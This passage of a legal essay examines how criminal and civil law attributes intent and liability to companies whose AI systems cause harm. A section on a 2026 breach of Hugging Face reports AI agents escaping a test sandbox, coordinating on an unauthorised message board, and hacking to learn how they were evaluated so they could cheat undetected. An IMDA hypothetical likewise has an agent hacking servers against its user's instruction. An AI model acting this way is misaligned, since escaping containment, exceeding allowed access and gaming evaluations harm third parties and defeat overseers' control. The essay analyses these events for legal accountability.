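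This identification principle makes it easy to convict small firms, whose owners do most things themselves, and hard to convict large ones. In 1990 a manslaughter case against the company that ran the *Herald of Free Enterprise* collapsed because prosecutors could not show that any of its senior people was personally guilty. Even a chief executive's guilt may not be enough to convict the company. In 2018 the courts dismissed the Serious Fraud Office's charges against Barclays over how it raised money during the 2008 financial crisis, because the bank's board had not given the chief executive and the finance director full authority over the deal.

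Parliament changed the rule in the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023. Since 26 December 2023, a company is guilty if one of its senior managers, acting within the scope of her authority, commits one of a list of economic offences that includes fraud, bribery and false accounting. A senior manager is anyone, whatever her job title, who plays a significant role in running the whole or a substantial part of the company's activities, or in deciding how to run them. The identification principle still governs offences outside the list, such as computer hacking. The Crime and Policing Bill, which was before the House of Lords at the start of 2026, would extend the new rule to every offence.

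American federal law has been stricter with companies since 1909, when the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a railway whose managers had given a sugar company illegal rebates. A company is liable for a crime committed by any employee, however junior, who acted within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. It can be liable even if it had forbidden the conduct.

Sometimes no single employee knows enough to be guilty. In the early 1980s a customer of the Bank of New England repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several cheques at once, each for less than that amount. The bank had to report such withdrawals and didn't. The trial judge told the jury that if one employee knew one part of the reporting rules, another knew a second part and another a third, the bank knew them all. A federal appeals court upheld the conviction in 1987, reasoning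 that companies divide knowledge among their staff and should not escape liability by doing so.

Collective knowledge is much better established than collective intent. The bank's offence also had to be wilful, and the appeals court based that finding on evidence that the bank had been flagrantly indifferent to its duties, not on its employees' combined states of mind. In 2010 another appeals court, in a civil case about false claims for government money, refused to combine the innocent knowledge of several employees into a guilty state of mind.

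Under Australia's federal Criminal Code, a company has the necessary intention, knowledge or recklessness if it authorised or permitted the offence. Prosecutors can prove this by showing that the company had a culture that directed, encouraged, tolerated or led to breaking the law. That culture includes the company's policies, rules and usual practices. This test fits modern organisations better than the search for a directing mind, but prosecutors have seldom used it, so there is little case law on what counts as a culture. The Australian law professor Elise Bant makes a related proposal, which she calls systems intentionality, that a company's intentions show in the systems it adopts and keeps running.

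Assume, for the sake of comparison, that the insurer's letters amount to fraud and that each rule covers the offence.

| Rule | Whose state of mind counts | Is the insurer guilty? |
|---|---|---|
| English identification principle | The directors and others in overall control | Probably not, unless they knew about the letters |
| English senior-manager rule | Anyone with a significant role in running a substantial part of the business | Yes, if the claims director committed the fraud |
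| American employer liability | Any employee acting partly for the company's benefit | Yes, if the doctor knowingly signed false letters for the insurer's benefit |
| Australian corporate culture | The company's own, as its policies and practices show it | Yes, if it tolerated the signing of unread claims |

### Choosing not to know

The claims director may say that he never knew what the doctor was doing. American criminal courts treat someone who deliberately avoids learning a fact much as if he knew it, and call this wilful blindness. The Supreme Court applied this criminal-law doctrine to a patent case, *Global-Tech v SEB* (2011), and held that a person is wilfully blind if he believes there is a high probability that a fact exists and takes deliberate steps to avoid learning it. In that case, a Hong Kong firm had copied a French company's deep fryer, then asked a lawyer whether its product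 infringed any American patents, without telling him that it was a copy.

Ignorance alone doesn't meet this test. If nobody suggested measuring the tool's errors, the claims director was careless at most. If the doctor told him she could not read the files, and he then cancelled an audit that would have shown how many refusals were wrong, he probably meets both parts, though much depends on whether anyone wrote the warning down.

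Some offences require only that the defendant was reckless, meaning that he consciously ignored a serious risk. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?* compares two American prosecutions. Indiana charged Ford with reckless homicide after the fuel tank of a Ford Pinto caught fire and three people died. Prosecutors argued that executives had known about the design flaw and put savings first, but the jury acquitted. In California, Marjorie Knoller kept two large dogs that killed a neighbour after about 30 earlier incidents and repeated warnings to her. The jury convicted her of second-degree murder, and the state's supreme court later held that the crime required only that she was aware her conduct endangered someone's life.

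The Indiana prosecutors also said that Ford knew of the danger, so warnings alone don't explain the difference. But 30 incidents with the same two dogs are harder to dismiss than a calculated risk in a car's design. A firm that keeps running an AI system after repeated near misses is closer to Knoller's position than one that knows only that such systems sometimes fail.

### Naming the person beforehand

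All these rules apply only after something has gone wrong, when it may turn out that the only person who knew was too junior for their knowledge to count. A regulator can instead make a firm say in advance who is responsible for what.

Britain made senior managers in finance personally answerable after the 2008 crisis, when hardly any senior bankers faced a personal penalty. The Senior Managers Regime has covered banks since 2016, insurers since 2018 and most other financial firms since 2019. Regulators must approve each senior manager, who has a written statement of what she is responsible for. If the firm breaks a rule in her area, the regulators can fine or ban her if they prove that she did not take the steps that someone in her position could reasonably be expected to take. They need not show that she intended the breach or knew about it. Parliament dropped an earlier plan to make the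 manager prove that she had taken those steps.

The case of the bank TSB closely resembles the insurer's position. In April 2018 TSB moved its customers' records to a new computer system that Sabis, a firm in the same corporate group, had built and would run. Many customers could not use their accounts, and services did not return to normal until December. Regulators fined TSB £48.65 million in 2022. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. Although Sabis had built the system, the regulator held Abarca responsible for not obtaining enough assurance that Sabis was ready, and for not making sure that the bank kept checking what Sabis and its subcontractors could do.

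Enforcement has been rare, though. In the best-known other case, the regulators fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, about £642,000 in 2018 for trying to find out who had written an anonymous letter. A separate criminal offence covers senior managers whose reckless decisions cause a bank to fail, but it produced no prosecutions in its first nine years. Supporters reply that the regime works mainly by making managers careful beforehand. Most firms told the Prudential Regulation Authority in a 2020 evaluation that it had improved behaviour, though they had an obvious reason to tell their regulator that.

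If the insurer were British, it would already have to name a senior manager for its operations and technology. When the British regulators asked in 2022 whether they should create a separate senior role for AI, most respondents thought the existing roles were enough. The claims director could probably not defend himself by saying the tool was opaque, because the question would be whether he took reasonable steps. Allowing 72 seconds for a task that takes 12 minutes is not a reasonable step, and one can judge that without understanding the model.

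American law reaches a similar result in the narrower field of food and drug safety, but with criminal penalties. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a food chain with about 36,000 employees. Government inspectors found rats in its Baltimore warehouse, wrote to him and found more when they came back. Park said he had passed the matter to subordinates he trusted. He was convicted and fined $250. In *United States v Park* (1975) the Supreme Court upheld the conviction because he had the authority to prevent or correct the violation and did not. The prosecution did not have to prove that he meant to break the law or had taken part in the violation. He could have defended himself by showing that he was powerless to prevent it.

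Penalties under this responsible corporate officer doctrine can be much heavier. After eggs from an Iowa company made many people ill with salmonella in 2010, two of its executives received three-month prison sentences, which an appeals court upheld in 2016. Critics object that the state should not imprison people without showing that they knew of the offence. The doctrine applies mainly to food, drugs, medical devices and some environmental offences. It could reach the head of a company whose AI diagnostic software breaks the rules for medical devices, but it would not ordinarily reach an insurer's decisions on claims.

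### A program has no mind to attribute

The named-person rules work with AI because they concern what a person did about a risk. Ordinary attribution is less suited to AI because a company that replaces ten employees with a program also removes ten people whose knowledge could have counted as the company's. Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* gives the example of a small trading firm that lets an AI agent buy and sell when its human traders are unavailable. If the agent manipulates the market, the firm's criminal liability still depends on the wrongful intent of particular employees, who may all have been asleep at the time.

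Krook describes an English case, *R v Chail* (2023), in which Jaswant Singh Chail, who was mentally ill, told a companion chatbot that he meant to kill the Queen. The chatbot called the plan wise and assured him that he could do it. Police arrested him with a crossbow in the grounds of a royal residence, and the judge found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason he had gone there. Krook thinks that a person who had sent the same messages would probably have been guilty as an accessory, since in English law even a few words of encouragement can be enough. The chatbot could not be guilty, and the judge did not consider whether the company behind it was liable.

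One traditional answer is to treat the program as a tool, so a company cannot say that its software acted on its own account. Dickinson Wright points out that the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential American summary of the law on acting for others, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it, not as an agent. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every American state has adopted, likewise binds people to contracts that their software makes, even if nobody reviewed them. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for what its website chatbot had told a customer, and rejected the argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own words.

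Treating software as a tool is enough to hold a company liable when liability doesn't depend on anyone's state of mind, because the software's output counts as the company's. It isn't enough when liability requires a guilty mind, because a tool has none to attribute to the company.

In the Singapore case of *Quoine v B2C2*, B2C2 traded cryptocurrency on Quoine's exchange using a program that set its own prices. Its programmer had given it a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, another cryptocurrency, in case it lost access to market data. In April 2017, when one ether was worth about 0.04 bitcoin, a fault at Quoine cut off the data. The exchange was automatically closing out other customers' loans, and it bought ether from B2C2 at about 250 times the market price. B2C2 gained more than 3,000 bitcoin. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

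Quoine argued that B2C2 could not enforce the trades because it knew that the buyers were mistaken about the price. But nobody at B2C2 had known about the trades as they happened. In 2020 the Court of Appeal held that the relevant knowledge was the programmer's, from the time he wrote the program until the trades took place. He had not set the price expecting somebody to trade at it by mistake, so B2C2 won its claim for breach of contract. Jonathan Mance, one of the five judges, dissented. He would have asked what an honest trader would have thought on seeing the trades, and such a trader would fairly clearly have thought the price was a mistake.

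The majority's approach suits a program like B2C2's, which always does the same thing with the same inputs, so its programmer's intentions largely determine what it does. The trial judge expressly limited his reasoning to such programs. The insurer's tool learned its rule from past claims, and its programmers may have no view on why it marked a particular patient's claim. The judges' question is more useful when asked about the people who kept using the tool and what they knew about its mistakes. An organisation often learns within weeks that its AI system is misbehaving, and from then on there is a human state of mind that can be attributed to the organisation.

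Mihailis Diamantis, a law professor at the University of Iowa, thinks this leaves too much out. In *Employed Algorithms* (2023), he argues that a company should answer for an algorithm as it does for an employee if it has substantial control over the algorithm and benefits substantially from it. Otherwise, he argues, companies can reduce their liability by automating. If an insurer would be guilty when ten clerks unlawfully rejected claims, it seems wrong that it would not be guilty when a program did the same. His earlier article, *The Extended Corporate Mind* (2020), draws on the philosophical idea that a notebook can function as part of someone's memory if they rely on it as other people rely on their own memories. An algorithm that does a company's thinking might likewise be part of the company's mind.

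The argument about automating is strong, but the proposal faces several difficulties:

- Employees have states of mind for the court to attribute. For an algorithm, the court would have to invent one. Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* describes what it calls a fictive approach, under which an AI agent has broken the law if a human who took the same action would have broken it. But the same action by a human may be a crime or an accident depending on what he was thinking.
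- Several companies may control an algorithm and benefit from it. The insurer chose the cut-off, the supplier trained the tool, and a developer rents out the model inside it. Diamantis's test could make all three its employers, or encourage each to give up just enough control to fall short.
- A company can be liable for an algorithm's mistake although everybody there took proper care. That may be acceptable when the consequence is compensation. It is harder to justify as a crime.
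- If the company pays the fine, the public may never learn which executive chose to use the algorithm.

Diamantis could answer the last two objections by pointing out that American employer liability already has both faults. A company in the United States can be guilty because one clerk broke the law against orders, and prosecutors often settle with companies without charging anyone. His proposal extends a doctrine that many lawyers think is too harsh on firms and too easy on the people who run them.

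### The breach of Hugging Face

The most prominent test of these rules so far is an attack that OpenAI's agents carried out in July 2026 on Hugging Face, a website where programmers share AI models and data. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) sets out the early account. OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack, with some of their usual cybersecurity restrictions reduced. It ran them in a sandbox whose only link to the internet was through a third-party program. On 9 July the models found a weakness in that program and escaped through it. Two days later they broke into the systems that run Hugging Face's service and carried out roughly 17,000 actions in less than two days, with little or no human direction.

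Hugging Face announced an intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI said on 21 July that the attackers were its own agents, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The research organisation METR then found that more than 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them had carried out the attack. OpenAI has called the attack the most severe activity of this kind by its models, and blames "models resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks".

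OpenAI therefore admits who did it, but it is less clear what its staff knew beforehand, and accounts differ on when the events began. Soham Mehta, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, told a panel in Washington that they began in a training run between May and July, Keith (2026) reports in *Panel*. Mehta said the agents had turned a software package manager into their message board, and that they attacked Hugging Face to learn how OpenAI was evaluating them, so that they could cheat undetected. If he is right, OpenAI had weeks in which it might have noticed the message board. Dickinson Wright adds that independent researchers have linked OpenAI's agents to a May attack on RubyGems, a registry of free software, which OpenAI says it is investigating. But the researchers made that connection later, so the attack doesn't show that OpenAI knew in May what its agents were doing.

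### Why intent is hard to prove

The main American law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. According to Alston & Bird (2026), a person who knowingly exploited a previously unknown weakness to enter another organisation's systems would clearly be committing a crime under the Act. Liability is less clear when an AI agent does this, because most offences in the Act require somebody to have accessed a computer intentionally, or to have intended to defraud or do damage.

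American employer liability does not solve this. A prosecutor needs an employee whose intention counts as OpenAI's, and no public evidence suggests that anyone there wanted to get into Hugging Face. Collective knowledge does not help much either. If one engineer knew about the reduced restrictions, another about the link to the outside and a third about the message board, they would together have known that a breach was possible without intending one.

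Cohen and colleagues, lawyers at Ballard Spahr, suggest that prosecutors could get round the problem by using section 1030(a)(5)(B), which covers a person who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and "recklessly causes damage". A prosecutor could argue that it is reckless to run a highly capable model with its safeguards deliberately off while it is connected to the internet, even by a restricted route. That seems a fair description of a reckless decision, but the section allows recklessness only for the damage. The access must still be intentional, so the same difficulty remains.

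They also rely on two earlier cases, which help less than they suppose. In 1988 Robert Morris released a program that copied itself between computers at universities and military sites, and it did far more damage than he intended. An appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991 because he had to intend only the access, not the damage. But Morris wrote the program to enter computers he had no permission to use, whereas OpenAI, as far as anyone knows, meant to contain its agents. In *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), a federal court allowed a claim that a software update had damaged customers' cars, but Porsche had sent that update deliberately.

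A prosecutor would have a stronger case with evidence that someone at OpenAI had realised the agents were getting out and let them continue. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports roughly that allegation in a civil suit. If it is true, the law on wilful blindness and conscious risk-taking could apply, though mainly to offences that don't require intentional access.

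An executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026 directs the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to hack computers, but it doesn't change what prosecutors must prove. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record, for any test with reduced safeguards, the risks they considered, how they planned to contain the models and who approved the decision. They recommend this as a defence against a charge of recklessness, but investigators could also use the record to identify who approved the test.

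### The lawsuits against OpenAI

On 29 September the non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco. It wants a court order barring OpenAI's agents from entering other people's systems without permission and requiring the company to change its development practices, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*. LASST says OpenAI is responsible for its agents' conduct and can't avoid the consequences by claiming "an AI did it". OpenAI calls the case "completely without merit" and points to its published report, its slower pace of development and a model it has held back.

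Hugging Face, which could most easily show that the attack harmed it, worked with OpenAI to repair the damage and is not part of the suit. LASST relies on two Californian laws. One is an anti-hacking statute that lets the owner or lessee of a hacked computer sue, and LASST is neither. The other is the Unfair Competition Law, which lets a claimant sue over a breach of another law if the claimant has itself lost money or property. Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident* reports that LASST bases its right to sue on the staff and resources it devoted to responding to the incident.

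In 2023 California's Supreme Court let a doctors' association sue an insurer on similar grounds, because the association had diverted staff to deal with a practice that threatened its existing mission. LASST would have to show that it spent the money for its ordinary work, not to bring a lawsuit.

It would also have trouble showing intent, since the anti-hacking statute covers a person who *knowingly* enters a computer without permission. LASST alleges that OpenAI switched off the software that restricts harmful cyber actions and then didn't supervise its agents carefully, which suggests negligence or recklessness rather than knowing entry. But the Unfair Competition Law also covers practices that are merely unfair, and LASST argues that it is unfair for OpenAI to make others bear the cost of its unsafe decisions. I expect this to be its more promising argument, because it doesn't require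 that anyone at OpenAI meant to hack anything.

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, had sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June, before the attack. The suit is mainly about ChatGPT. According to Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech*, Florida says the company knowingly released an unsafe product that facilitates self-harm and violence, and the dispute extends to a shooting at Florida State University, for which OpenAI says ChatGPT is not responsible. The suit makes ten claims under consumer protection law, according to Tech Times' *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman as States Open New Front* (2026).

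Allegations about rogue agents entered the case in late September, when Uthmeier asked for a temporary injunction. It would stop OpenAI from developing new models without safety measures approved by a third party, from advertising ChatGPT as safe or reliable, and from offering it to minors in Florida. Dickinson Wright reports that Florida also alleges tens of thousands of instances in which AI developers' products bypassed their restrictions, escaped sandboxes or tried to avoid monitoring. Uthmeier had earlier widened an investigation of the company to consider criminal charges, according to *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing* (Rohrer, 2026).

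The only ruling so far came in September, when a federal judge sent Florida's case back to the state courts (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). On 9 November, Dickinson Wright still described Florida as asking for the injunction. Texas has since brought a similar suit over ChatGPT that also names Altman (FOX 7 Austin, *Texas sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety claims and alleged harm to minors*). OpenAI has responded to both states by saying it wants rules for the whole industry, not for one company.

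Park was liable because of his position, but Florida's courts have generally held an officer personally liable for a company's deceptive practices only if he took a direct part in them. The state will therefore need evidence of what Altman himself said or approved. His public statements about ChatGPT's safety may provide some, but they are less useful for the Hugging Face breach, where the important decisions were technical ones about a test and nobody has said publicly who made them.

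### The AI Agent Accountability Act

On 1 October 2026 Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat from Connecticut, announced a bill aimed at the gap in the hacking law. According to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology, the bill treats the operators of AI agents differently from the developers.

| | What somebody would have to prove | The Hugging Face breach |
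|---|---|---|
| Main access offence today | That a person intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation | No employee is known to have intended it |
| The bill's test for operators | That the operator knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused damage or loss by hacking | OpenAI knowingly ran the agents, so the dispute would be about recklessness |
| The bill's test for developers | That the developer knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack and did not put reasonable safeguards in place | OpenAI was testing that very ability, so the dispute would be about the safeguards |

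Developers would face criminal as well as civil liability. The federal and state attorneys general could also sue to stop an operator or developer that commits, attempts or conspires to commit a hacking offence.

The developer's test is the larger change. Liability would depend on what the company knew and did rather than on what somebody wanted, and the company's own records should largely show that. The operator's test is less clear, at least in summary. An agent can't be reckless in the legal sense, since it has no mind with which to ignore a risk. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* describes a newspaper article, published two days before the announcement, in which Hawley wrote of users who deploy agents "in a reckless way", and that makes more sense. If the recklessness has to be the operator's, a business that buys an agent with ordinary safeguards and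 gives it ordinary tasks faces little risk of liability.

In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI would be both developer and operator. But the US Constitution forbids criminal laws that apply to past conduct, so no prosecutor could use the bill against OpenAI for what happened in July.

The bill is unlikely to become law soon. Hawley's press release says the senators "announced" it, while some news reports say they introduced it. Congress had not passed it by early November, and any bill still pending when this Congress ends in early January 2027 lapses. Most of Hawley's party is unenthusiastic. At a Senate hearing on 30 September, his fellow Republicans mostly stressed the need to keep ahead of China, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). The White House prefers voluntary commitments, and had just got six technology companies to sign one that Trump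 called "morally binding". Richard Blumenthal, a Democratic senator, replied that a company could simply choose to stop being morally bound (Krishnan, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*, 2026).

RedState's *Chinese Hackers Pose As Former White House Official to Target AI Experts* (2026), an opinion piece on a conservative website, argues that the people who commit a crime should answer for it, and that Hawley's plan is like making a car manufacturer pay when robbers use its car to get away. The comparison works for a criminal who uses somebody else's model to write phishing emails. Under American law, knowing that some customers are criminals is not usually enough to make a company liable. Just Security contrasts the managers of Backpage, a website whose staff edited prostitution advertisements to help them pass moderation, with FedEx, which prosecutors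 accused of continuing to ship drugs for illegal online pharmacies after repeated warnings. Three of Backpage's officers were convicted at trial after two others had pleaded guilty, but the government dropped the FedEx case four days into the trial.

In the Hugging Face case, however, no outsider told the agents to attack, and the company that built them was also running them. A closer comparison is a manufacturer whose own car drives off its test track and into somebody's house.

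A more serious objection is that "had reason to know" is close to negligence, and people do not normally go to prison for negligence. The panellists in Washington warned against assuming that a developer had criminal intent because its agent broke the law. The bill's critics could accept the same test for a civil penalty but not for a crime. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the Senate hearing that hacking laws could be hard to apply because they require proof of intent, and he encouraged Congress to make AI developers strictly liable. A civil rule of that kind would not require proof of fault, but it could not fairly carry a prison sentence.

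The legal test may also discourage developers from measuring their agents' hacking skills, because a developer that measures nothing can say it did not know what its agents could do. The words "reason to know" are meant to cover such a developer, but a prosecutor would have to prove what it should have found. A bill that also required these measurements would remove the incentive to avoid them. When anyone may download a model, other people can remove its safeguards after release. The developer could still be liable if it had reason to expect that, but the bill's summary does not say how much it would have to do about it.

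Murphy says the bill would force the heads of big AI companies to develop responsibly or "face prison time". But the tests that MeriTalk describes apply to operators and developers, which will nearly always be companies, and a company cannot go to prison. Unless the bill also names a responsible officer, as Britain's regime does, or makes one liable by position, as in Park's case, a prosecutor would have to prove that a particular executive knew what the agents could do and was personally at fault for the missing safeguards. The problem of many hands would make this difficult in a company of several thousand people.

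## Compensation claims when several parties had a hand in the harm

Even if a court punished the insurer or its claims director, the patient would still have gone without his treatment. To get compensation, he has to bring a civil claim and prove it on the balance of probabilities, meaning it is more likely than not to be true.

His simplest claim is for breach of contract. If his policy covered the treatment, the insurer owed him the money, whether the mistake came from the doctor, the tool or a lost letter. But this claim may not be worth much, because many Americans get their health insurance through an employer, and the federal law on employers' benefit plans generally lets them recover only the benefit the insurer withheld. If going without treatment has left him permanently disabled, he may have to claim for the disability in tort (the law of civil wrongs other than breach of contract)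 and sue the companies behind the insurer, with which he has no contract.

The usual tort claim is negligence, for which the claimant must prove a duty of care, a breach, causation and a loss that is not too remote.

### Duty, breach and causation

In spring 2026 Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) asked more than 20 lawyers, academics, officials and company representatives how the law of negligence applies to AI agents. IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026) reports their discussions of an invented case in which a user, Alice, tells her agent to book a popular class when registration opens at midnight. The agent needs a document with her details, but the cloud company that stores it is down for maintenance, so the agent hacks into the company's servers. This prolongs the outage and exposes other customers' data, and thieves use some of it to steal their identities.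 Alice had told the agent to ask before doing anything drastic, but according to its recorded reasoning, she was asleep and the class might fill up.

The group agreed that each firm behind the agent could foresee that its carelessness might harm the cloud company and its customers. It was less sure that any of the firms owed them a duty of care, because a duty to everyone an agent might affect would be a duty to the whole world. The patient has a better case against the tool's supplier, which sold the tool specifically to judge claims by people like him. The developer of the language model inside the tool has a more distant connection to him, because it rents the model out for countless purposes. Courts in many common-law countries are also reluctant to recognise a duty to protect strangers from purely financial loss, so the patient might have had no negligence claim against the supplier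 if he had paid for the treatment himself and stayed well.

Breach depends on what each company could control. The developer chooses the training data and can test for general faults, the supplier can test the tool on real claims, and the insurer sets the cut-off and the doctor's workload. The patient can most easily show a breach by the insurer, which gave the doctor far too little time. The developer may reply that it warned its customers about errors, and a warning can count as reasonable care. IMDA's group worried that if every company in the chain could meet its duty with a warning, the risk would fall on the person least able to do anything about it.

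The division of labour hurts the patient most when he has to prove causation, which means showing that he would have been better off if the defendant had been careful. In the earlier example, a hospital letter disappeared between the insurer's system and the supplier's. The insurer can argue that a doctor with 12 minutes but no letter would still have refused the claim. The supplier can argue that its tool correctly scored the file it received. Even if the patient wins on both points, he must still show that the treatment would probably have worked. If it works in only 40 per cent of patients, many courts would award him nothing for the disability.

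The last requirement helps him a little. A loss is too remote if nobody could reasonably have foreseen that kind of harm, but it generally doesn't matter whether anyone could have foreseen how it would happen. IMDA gives the example of a firm whose trading agent steals from other people's accounts. The firm may not have expected theft, but it should have expected that a trading agent might lose people money. Likewise, it is enough that the supplier could reasonably have foreseen that some patients would go without treatment.

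Courts have sometimes relaxed the rule on causation. In *Summers v Tice* (1948), two hunters had carelessly fired towards a third man. A pellet hit him in the eye, and he could not show which of them had fired it. California's Supreme Court required each hunter to prove that the pellet was not his, and as neither could, both were liable. The patient could make the same argument against the insurer and the supplier, but would first have to prove that both were careless, which was clear in the hunters' case.

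### Getting the evidence

The companies hold most of the evidence. In the United States, a claimant whose case survives an early challenge can demand internal documents and question witnesses under oath. Patients suing Cigna obtained nearly 2.1 million pages this way. But claimants must allege enough facts to survive that challenge before they see any of this evidence. In much of continental Europe, claimants can usually obtain only documents they can already identify.

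Some members of IMDA's group thought it nearly impossible for a claimant to pinpoint what went wrong inside a trained model, because nobody can say how much training data would have been enough or whether people labelled all of it correctly. Others thought courts deal with difficult evidence all the time. The patient can avoid much of the problem by suing over choices that people made, such as how many claims the doctor had to approve, which he can prove without an expert on neural networks.

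A court can also make the defendants explain themselves. In *Ybarra v Spangard* (1944), a man woke from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder and could not say who had hurt him because he had been unconscious. California's Supreme Court held that he could call on all the doctors and nurses who had been in charge of him to explain the injury. The patient whose claim passed between several companies was in a similar position. However, courts have applied this ruling cautiously, and he would be asking them to extend it from one operating theatre to a chain of firms that may never have dealt with each other.

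### Who pays when several are liable

Suppose he wins against all three companies. His losses are $900,000, and the court finds the insurer 50 per cent at fault, the supplier 30 per cent and the developer 20 per cent. The supplier is bankrupt. Under joint and several liability, he can recover the full amount from any one of the companies, which can then claim contributions from the others. Under several liability, each company owes him only its own share.

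| | Joint and several liability | Several liability |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer | Pays $900,000, then recovers $180,000 from the developer | Pays $450,000 |
| Developer | Pays the insurer $180,000 | Pays $180,000 |
| Supplier | Pays nothing | Pays nothing |
| The patient receives | $900,000 | $630,000 |

English law generally applies joint and several liability to an injury that cannot be divided up, so the victim can recover full compensation from any one of the parties responsible. American states differ. In California each defendant is jointly liable for financial losses such as medical bills, but pays only its own share of compensation for pain and suffering. Florida has mostly abandoned joint liability. In August 2025 a federal jury there became the first in the country to find Tesla liable for a crash involving its Autopilot system, according to *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel,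 2025). The jury put a third of the fault on Tesla and the rest on the driver, so Tesla owed about $43 million of the $129 million in compensation. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla.

Critics of joint liability object that a company 10 per cent at fault may have to pay for everything because it is the only one with money. That is hard on the company, but somebody has to bear the bankrupt supplier's share, and the patient did nothing wrong. The insurer chose the supplier and could have checked its finances or required it to carry insurance, which the patient could not do. Joint liability also suits AI supply chains because the companies can dispute their shares and the caps in their contracts after the patient has been paid. But he must first prove his case against at least one of them.

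### Saying that the AI did it

A defendant might hope to avoid all this by blaming the system. Air Canada tried something similar in a small claims case that Jake Moffatt brought without a lawyer. After Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, the airline's website chatbot said that a passenger could buy a ticket and apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days, but it linked to a page with the opposite rule. Moffatt bought two tickets for C$1,630.36, and the airline refused a partial refund, although an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

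In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers (2024) remarks that this in effect made the chatbot "a separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions, and calls it "a remarkable submission". The phrase "a separate legal entity" is the tribunal's, although many accounts attribute it to the airline. The airline's actual argument was broader and odder, since it would also have excused the airline for what its human staff told customers.

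Rivers treated the chatbot as part of the website and found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation. The airline had not taken reasonable care to keep the chatbot accurate, and a customer had no reason to check one part of the website against another. Air Canada relied on its contract terms without producing them, and it offered no evidence of what the bereavement fare would have been. Rivers therefore assumed that such evidence would not have helped the airline and accepted Moffatt's figure. Moffatt won C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

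The decision doesn't bind other courts, and the case was much easier than the patient's. One company ran the website, the customer dealt directly with it, a screenshot proved what the chatbot had said, and nobody had to establish who built the chatbot.

California has put a similar rule in a statute, known as AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026. When someone claims that an AI system harmed them, a defendant that developed, modified or used the system may not argue that it caused the harm autonomously. But the statute creates no new liability. The claimant must still prove everything that the law already required, and the defendant may still:

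- raise any other defence
- present evidence about causation and about whether the harm was foreseeable
- present evidence that somebody else was partly at fault.

Under AB 316, the supplier of the insurer's tool could not defend itself in a Californian court by saying that the tool acted autonomously, but it could describe the same event as a fault that no reasonable test would have revealed. That defence at least depends on what the supplier tested, which people can check. Companies can also still blame one another. The supplier could blame the developer, and because California divides compensation for pain and suffering by fault, that would reduce what the supplier owes.

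### *Mobley v. Workday*

Discrimination law gave Derek Mobley a way to bring a claim against a software supplier. In 2023 he sued Workday, rather than the employers that used its hiring software, alleging that its tools disadvantaged applicants because of their race, age or disability. He says those employers turned him down for more than 100 jobs, sometimes within hours.

The judge, Rita Lin, first dismissed the case in January 2024 because he had not alleged enough to show that Workday was an employment agency. In July she let him proceed on a different theory, that Workday was the employers' agent. An agent here is a person or company that acts for another, not an AI agent. The law firm Proskauer reports that she found it plausible that the employers had delegated to Workday their traditional role of rejecting candidates or choosing whom to interview. The statutes cover employers' agents,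 so a supplier that does this job for them is still subject to the law.

Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but kept those of disparate impact, under which a practice can be unlawful because it excludes too many members of a protected group. These claims do not require proof of intent, so they avoid the difficulty prosecutors have in finding a guilty mind when AI is involved.

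Workday denies discriminating. The company said that its customers "maintain full control of their hiring processes", according to The Spokesman-Review's *AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims*. But the July order in *Mobley v. Workday* (2024) cites the company's website as advertising that its software could save time by "automatically dispositioning or moving candidates forward". Telling customers one thing and a court another is one of the signs of concealment described earlier, but there is also an innocent explanation, since customers can choose whether to use the automatic features.

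In June 2026 Lin let claims under California's own discrimination law go ahead. Workday had argued that it could be liable only if its customers were. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that she held that Workday answers directly under Californian law for its own part in screening applicants. That should help people turned down by dozens of employers, who would otherwise also have to establish each employer's liability.

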